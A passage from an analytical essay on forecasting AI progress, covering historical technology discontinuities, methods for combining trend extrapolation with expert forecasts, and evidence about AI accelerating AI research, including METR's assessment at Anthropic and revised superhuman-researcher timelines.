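Extrapolation works only while a trend continues, so its weight should depend partly on how often trends break. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology and measured each one in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stands at 600 units, has been rising by two units a year, and reaches 800 five years later. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 100 years instead of five, so it counts as a jump of 95 years.

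AI Impacts classed a jump of 10 to 100 years as moderate and anything bigger as large. It called a jump "robust" if it judged, subjectively, that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to fall well outside it.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* covers 38 trends in 21 areas, including bridges, explosives and chess programs. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress, and 15 had a large one. Only 12 (32%) had a jump that was both large and robust, and ten events caused all of these. Nuclear weapons, for example, were a jump of about 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per kilogram of explosive. Another five events caused robust jumps of 10 to 100 years.

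AI Impacts chose areas where a jump seemed likely, so it treats its figures as a loose upper limit for similar technologies. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately found a "big" discontinuity in 12 of 50 technologies. If a third of those met AI Impacts' stricter standard, as the post supposes, the share would be 8%. Even in AI Impacts' sample, only 1.4% of new data points were large, robust jumps. This evidence suggests that a forecaster looking a year or two ahead would rarely be wrong to assume that no such jump will happen.

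The result is much less useful for AI because it measures jumps in years of past progress. If time horizons double every seven months, ten years of progress, the threshold for a moderate jump, is 17 doublings, or about 145,000-fold. To meet that threshold, AI systems would have to go straight from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a person about 70 years of full-time work. A sudden hundredfold increase would make almost any forecast badly wrong, but it would count as less than four years of progress.

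AI Impacts found no jump in the ratings of chess programs between 1984 and 2018 equal to ten or more years of prior progress. It also found no such jump in image recognition when AlexNet won a contest in 2012, although that result persuaded much of the field to switch to neural networks.

A count of jumps also leaves out changes in a trend's slope. These sometimes accompany a jump. The airspeed record rose by about 16 miles an hour each year until 1956, when one aircraft beat it by 19 years' worth of progress. After that, it rose by 129 miles an hour each year. But AI time horizons went from doubling every seven months to doubling about every four without a jump of this size, and changes like this have mattered more for AI forecasts than jumps have.

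The choice of curve can even determine whether a jump appears in the data. Between 1637 and 1876, the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships made 11 jumps of more than ten years' progress when measured against a linear or exponential trend, and none when measured against a hyperbolic one. AI forecasters face the same problem when they choose between a constant doubling time and one that keeps shrinking.

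The study provides little evidence about dated milestones, because a first success has no earlier progress to compare it with. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* excludes rises from zero for this reason. It also reviews arguments that AGI will arrive in a sudden jump and finds them "uncompelling, but not decisively so".

### Pooling a trend with an expert forecast

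Green and Armstrong recommend combining forecasts from different methods. A hypothetical example illustrates how much the combined forecast depends on the weight given to each method. Suppose a trend implies that AI systems will complete 100-hour tasks by a certain date, while a panel of experts predicts 200-hour tasks. Suppose also that, in log units, the trend forecast has a standard deviation of 0.6 and the experts state a standard deviation of 0.3 for theirs.

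A common way to pool forecasts is to weight each by the inverse of its variance, which is the standard deviation squared. That gives the trend 1/0.36, or 2.8, and the experts 1/0.09, or 11.1. The experts therefore get 80% of the weight. The average has to be taken in logarithms, and because the experts' figure is twice the trend's, the result is:

pooled forecast = 100 × 2^0.80 = 174 hours

Now suppose the experts' past errors were three times as large as their stated ranges implied, as can happen with overconfident experts. Their standard deviation should then be 0.9, which reduces their weight to 31%:

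pooled forecast = 100 × 2^0.31 = 124 hours

The experts still estimate 200 hours, and the trend still gives 100. The forecast fell by 50 hours only because the forecaster stopped assuming that the experts' ranges were as reliable as stated.

The 0.9 is also an estimate. If it came from only six past forecasts, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.7, which would put the pooled forecast anywhere from 140 to 108 hours. AI forecasters rarely have many more resolved forecasts than that from one panel, so they can't justify a precise weight, but they can avoid giving most of the weight to whoever sounds most certain.

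Inverse-variance weights also assume that the two errors are independent, and for AI they almost certainly aren't. Experts have seen METR's chart and often start from it. A chip shortage or a new training method would push the outcome away from both forecasts in the same direction. If T and E are the standard deviations of the trend and the experts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the best weight for the experts is:

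expert weight = (T² − ρTE) / (T² + E² − 2ρTE)

With a correlation of 0.5, the experts' weight falls from 31% to 14% and the pooled forecast falls to 110 hours. The pooled forecast's standard deviation is 0.59, barely below the 0.60 of the trend alone. At a correlation of two-thirds, the experts' weight reaches zero.

An expert panel that mostly repeats the trend with some adjustments adds very little, even if its members are well informed. It would be more useful to ask them what they know that could make the extrapolation wrong.

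### Letting experts choose the rate of progress

Forecasters can also combine the methods by using expert judgement to set inputs to the extrapolation, instead of averaging the two forecasts. Sievert and colleagues used experts' ratings of a component's complexity to help set its learning rate. Engineers can probably judge complexity better than they can guess a price in 2040.

Geothermal power is a good test case because trend extrapolation and expert judgement point in opposite directions. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Mueller, Steffen and Schmidt listed all 514 geothermal plants built over seventy years and found costs for 206 of them. Costs rose by about 20% with each doubling of capacity (90% interval 3% to 41%). In 2024, the International Energy Agency used expert elicitation to project that costs could fall by up to 80% by 2035.

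The researchers interviewed 51 geothermal experts about why costs had risen. Developers had used up the best sites first, and the rock varies so much between sites that they have to customise each project. Drilling crews also learn much of their skill on the job and can't easily pass it on. The researchers then used technology characteristics and expert ratings to assess two newer designs that don't depend on natural underground water. They concluded that within a suitable country, the costs of these designs might fall faster than those of the existing technology have, but that their global costs probably won't fall as rapidly as those of other renewables.

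This seems more believable than extending the old cost increases to a new design or accepting an 80% fall. But the experts were explaining past costs, so their explanations don't show that the method works for forecasting. The costs of the newer plants in the 2030s will be a better test.

An AI version might ask experts to rate kinds of work, instead of components, on how easily a program can check the result, how clear the instructions are, and how many past examples developers have for training. Forecasters would then look up how quickly AI had improved at work with similar ratings. AI improved faster than surveyed researchers expected at programming and mathematics, where results are easy to check. Models still do poorly on METR's experiment-design task, which is hard to check.

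These cases suggested the idea, so they can't also confirm it. To test it, researchers would need to publish ratings for a range of work now and measure progress over the next couple of years. They would also need many more measurements of hard-to-check work.

Another mixed method, judgemental bootstrapping, fits a statistical model to experts' own forecasts and then uses the model in place of the experts. This can help because people are inconsistent. Green and Armstrong cite a study in which seven software professionals estimated the work needed for the same six projects twice, at least a month apart. The two sets of estimates had a median difference of 50%. A fitted model was more accurate than unaided experts in 8 of 11 comparisons, but it typically reduced errors by only about 6%.

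Bootstrapping failed in one case where the experts relied heavily on a misleading clue. AI forecasters could easily make the same mistake, and some did when they judged Cybench by how hard its tasks sounded. A model fitted to their forecasts would have repeated the mistake more consistently.

AI systems could also supply some of the judgements, since they now forecast about as well as skilled people on general questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI forecasting bots on Metaculus. AI systems could rate thousands of tasks cheaply, but they draw on the same papers as human experts and would probably share many of their errors.

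### When AI speeds up AI research

Forecasting is hardest if AI starts to speed up AI research, because each advance then affects how fast the next ones come. A forecaster can't learn how strong this effect will be from years when people did nearly all the research.

Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic trying to measure directly how much AI was speeding up AI development, using internal performance data, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

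The figure of two is uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR also says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the argument, including the reasons for the 80%.

As Cotra explains, a doubling would mean that AI was multiplying researchers' labour by much more than two. If more computing power and better methods had each contributed one unit of progress a year, doubling the total to four units with computing power growing as before would require three units from better methods. Finding better methods takes computing power for experiments as well as researchers' labour. If both matter equally and output rises with the square root of each, tripling the output without extra computing power takes nine times the labour.

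Cotra puts this at four to nine times, and perhaps ten today because researchers have already used up the easier ideas. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times. The two estimates are close, but both are rough, and people can easily overestimate how much a tool helps them.

Five days after METR's assessment came out, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast, which is roughly 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. This put AI's contribution five months ahead of their original scenario. They now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best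 human researchers working without AI. They reached this date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only runs with a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line trend in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to investigate | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how much each gain in capability speeds up software research | July or December 2027 |
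| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Exponential trend in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The dates are close together, but they aren't five independent forecasts, because most of them depend on the same METR assessment or on other information from Anthropic. If AI's contribution were smaller than METR thinks, several of the dates would move later. For instance, if the total acceleration were 1.4 and AI's share were still 80%, the acceleration from AI would be only about 1.3.

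Such a speed-up was also very unlikely according to the group's own model. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version put the chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November at under 4%. Either the model was badly wrong or METR's estimate is too high. Keeping only the model's runs that match 1.7 assumes that the model was wrong. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the forecast moved later, because AI's contribution grew more slowly in the runs that met both conditions than in the others. They call their analysis of what went wrong with the model highly preliminary.

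The update combines both methods. Its curves are extrapolations, but their most important input is METR's judgement about how much of the acceleration came from AI.

In October, by contrast, Google reported in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It added that AI is automating some parts of the research but that people remain involved. Then, in an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

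These statements can both be true. AI might be doing a lot of useful work that only makes up for ideas getting harder to find, which would leave overall progress on its old trend. The lab may also have sped up after it collected the evidence for the report. Or the difference may reflect the lab's purposes, since it has to defend the findings in a safety report and can use an interview to promote new models. "A major factor" is too vague to test, so the interview is weaker evidence than the report or METR's assessment.

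Google and Anthropic could also be progressing at different rates, which would fit METR's lower figure of 1.4 when it included other companies. If so, a trend based on the whole industry might not show an acceleration at the leading company until it was well under way.

Public data may not reveal an acceleration quickly either. If the time horizon is 40 hours in November 2026 and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it would be about 400 hours a year later. If the doubling time immediately fell to 1.8 months, it would be about 4,000 hours, or two years of full-time work. But after only three months, the two paths would be at roughly 70 and 130 hours. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was far wider than that gap, although newer and longer tasks should narrow future intervals.

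### Leaning on trends, on experts or on neither

There is a good case for relying on trends when forecasting the next year or so, and for quantities that someone already measures. Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament did no better than a simple trend rule, and people who overruled the recent trend in AI capability, as Cotra and Todd did, have often moved the forecast in the wrong direction. But this evidence doesn't help forecasters choose which years of data to extend, and relying on the recent trend would have failed for training compute in 2018.

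The argument for experts is strongest where the data are private. Anyone can extend METR's public chart, but only a few people have seen the evidence that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Experts also predicted a fall in offshore wind costs that a trend rule would have missed, although they underestimated its size. AI may now be close to a similar change that a trend rule would miss. However, the people who know most about an AI company usually work there, and may gain from making its progress sound faster or safer than it is. Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. METR is more independent than company staff, although Anthropic decided what METR could see and publish.

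Sarma and colleagues prefer not to rely heavily on any forecast of AGI. Too few forecasts have resolved to show whose probabilities are reliable, and people with similar training who look at the same data often disagree. They recommend preparing for several plausible futures, monitoring progress much more often than once a year, and deciding in advance which developments should trigger a change of plan. Governments already prepare for unlikely wars this way, without first agreeing on how likely they are.

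This avoids false precision, but governments can't prepare equally for everything, so they need at least a rough probability to decide what to spend. They also need to know how soon a trigger might come. One trigger Sarma and colleagues suggest is AI completing software projects that take several weeks. If METR's latest trend continues, AI would have even odds of completing a two-week task by about March 2027.
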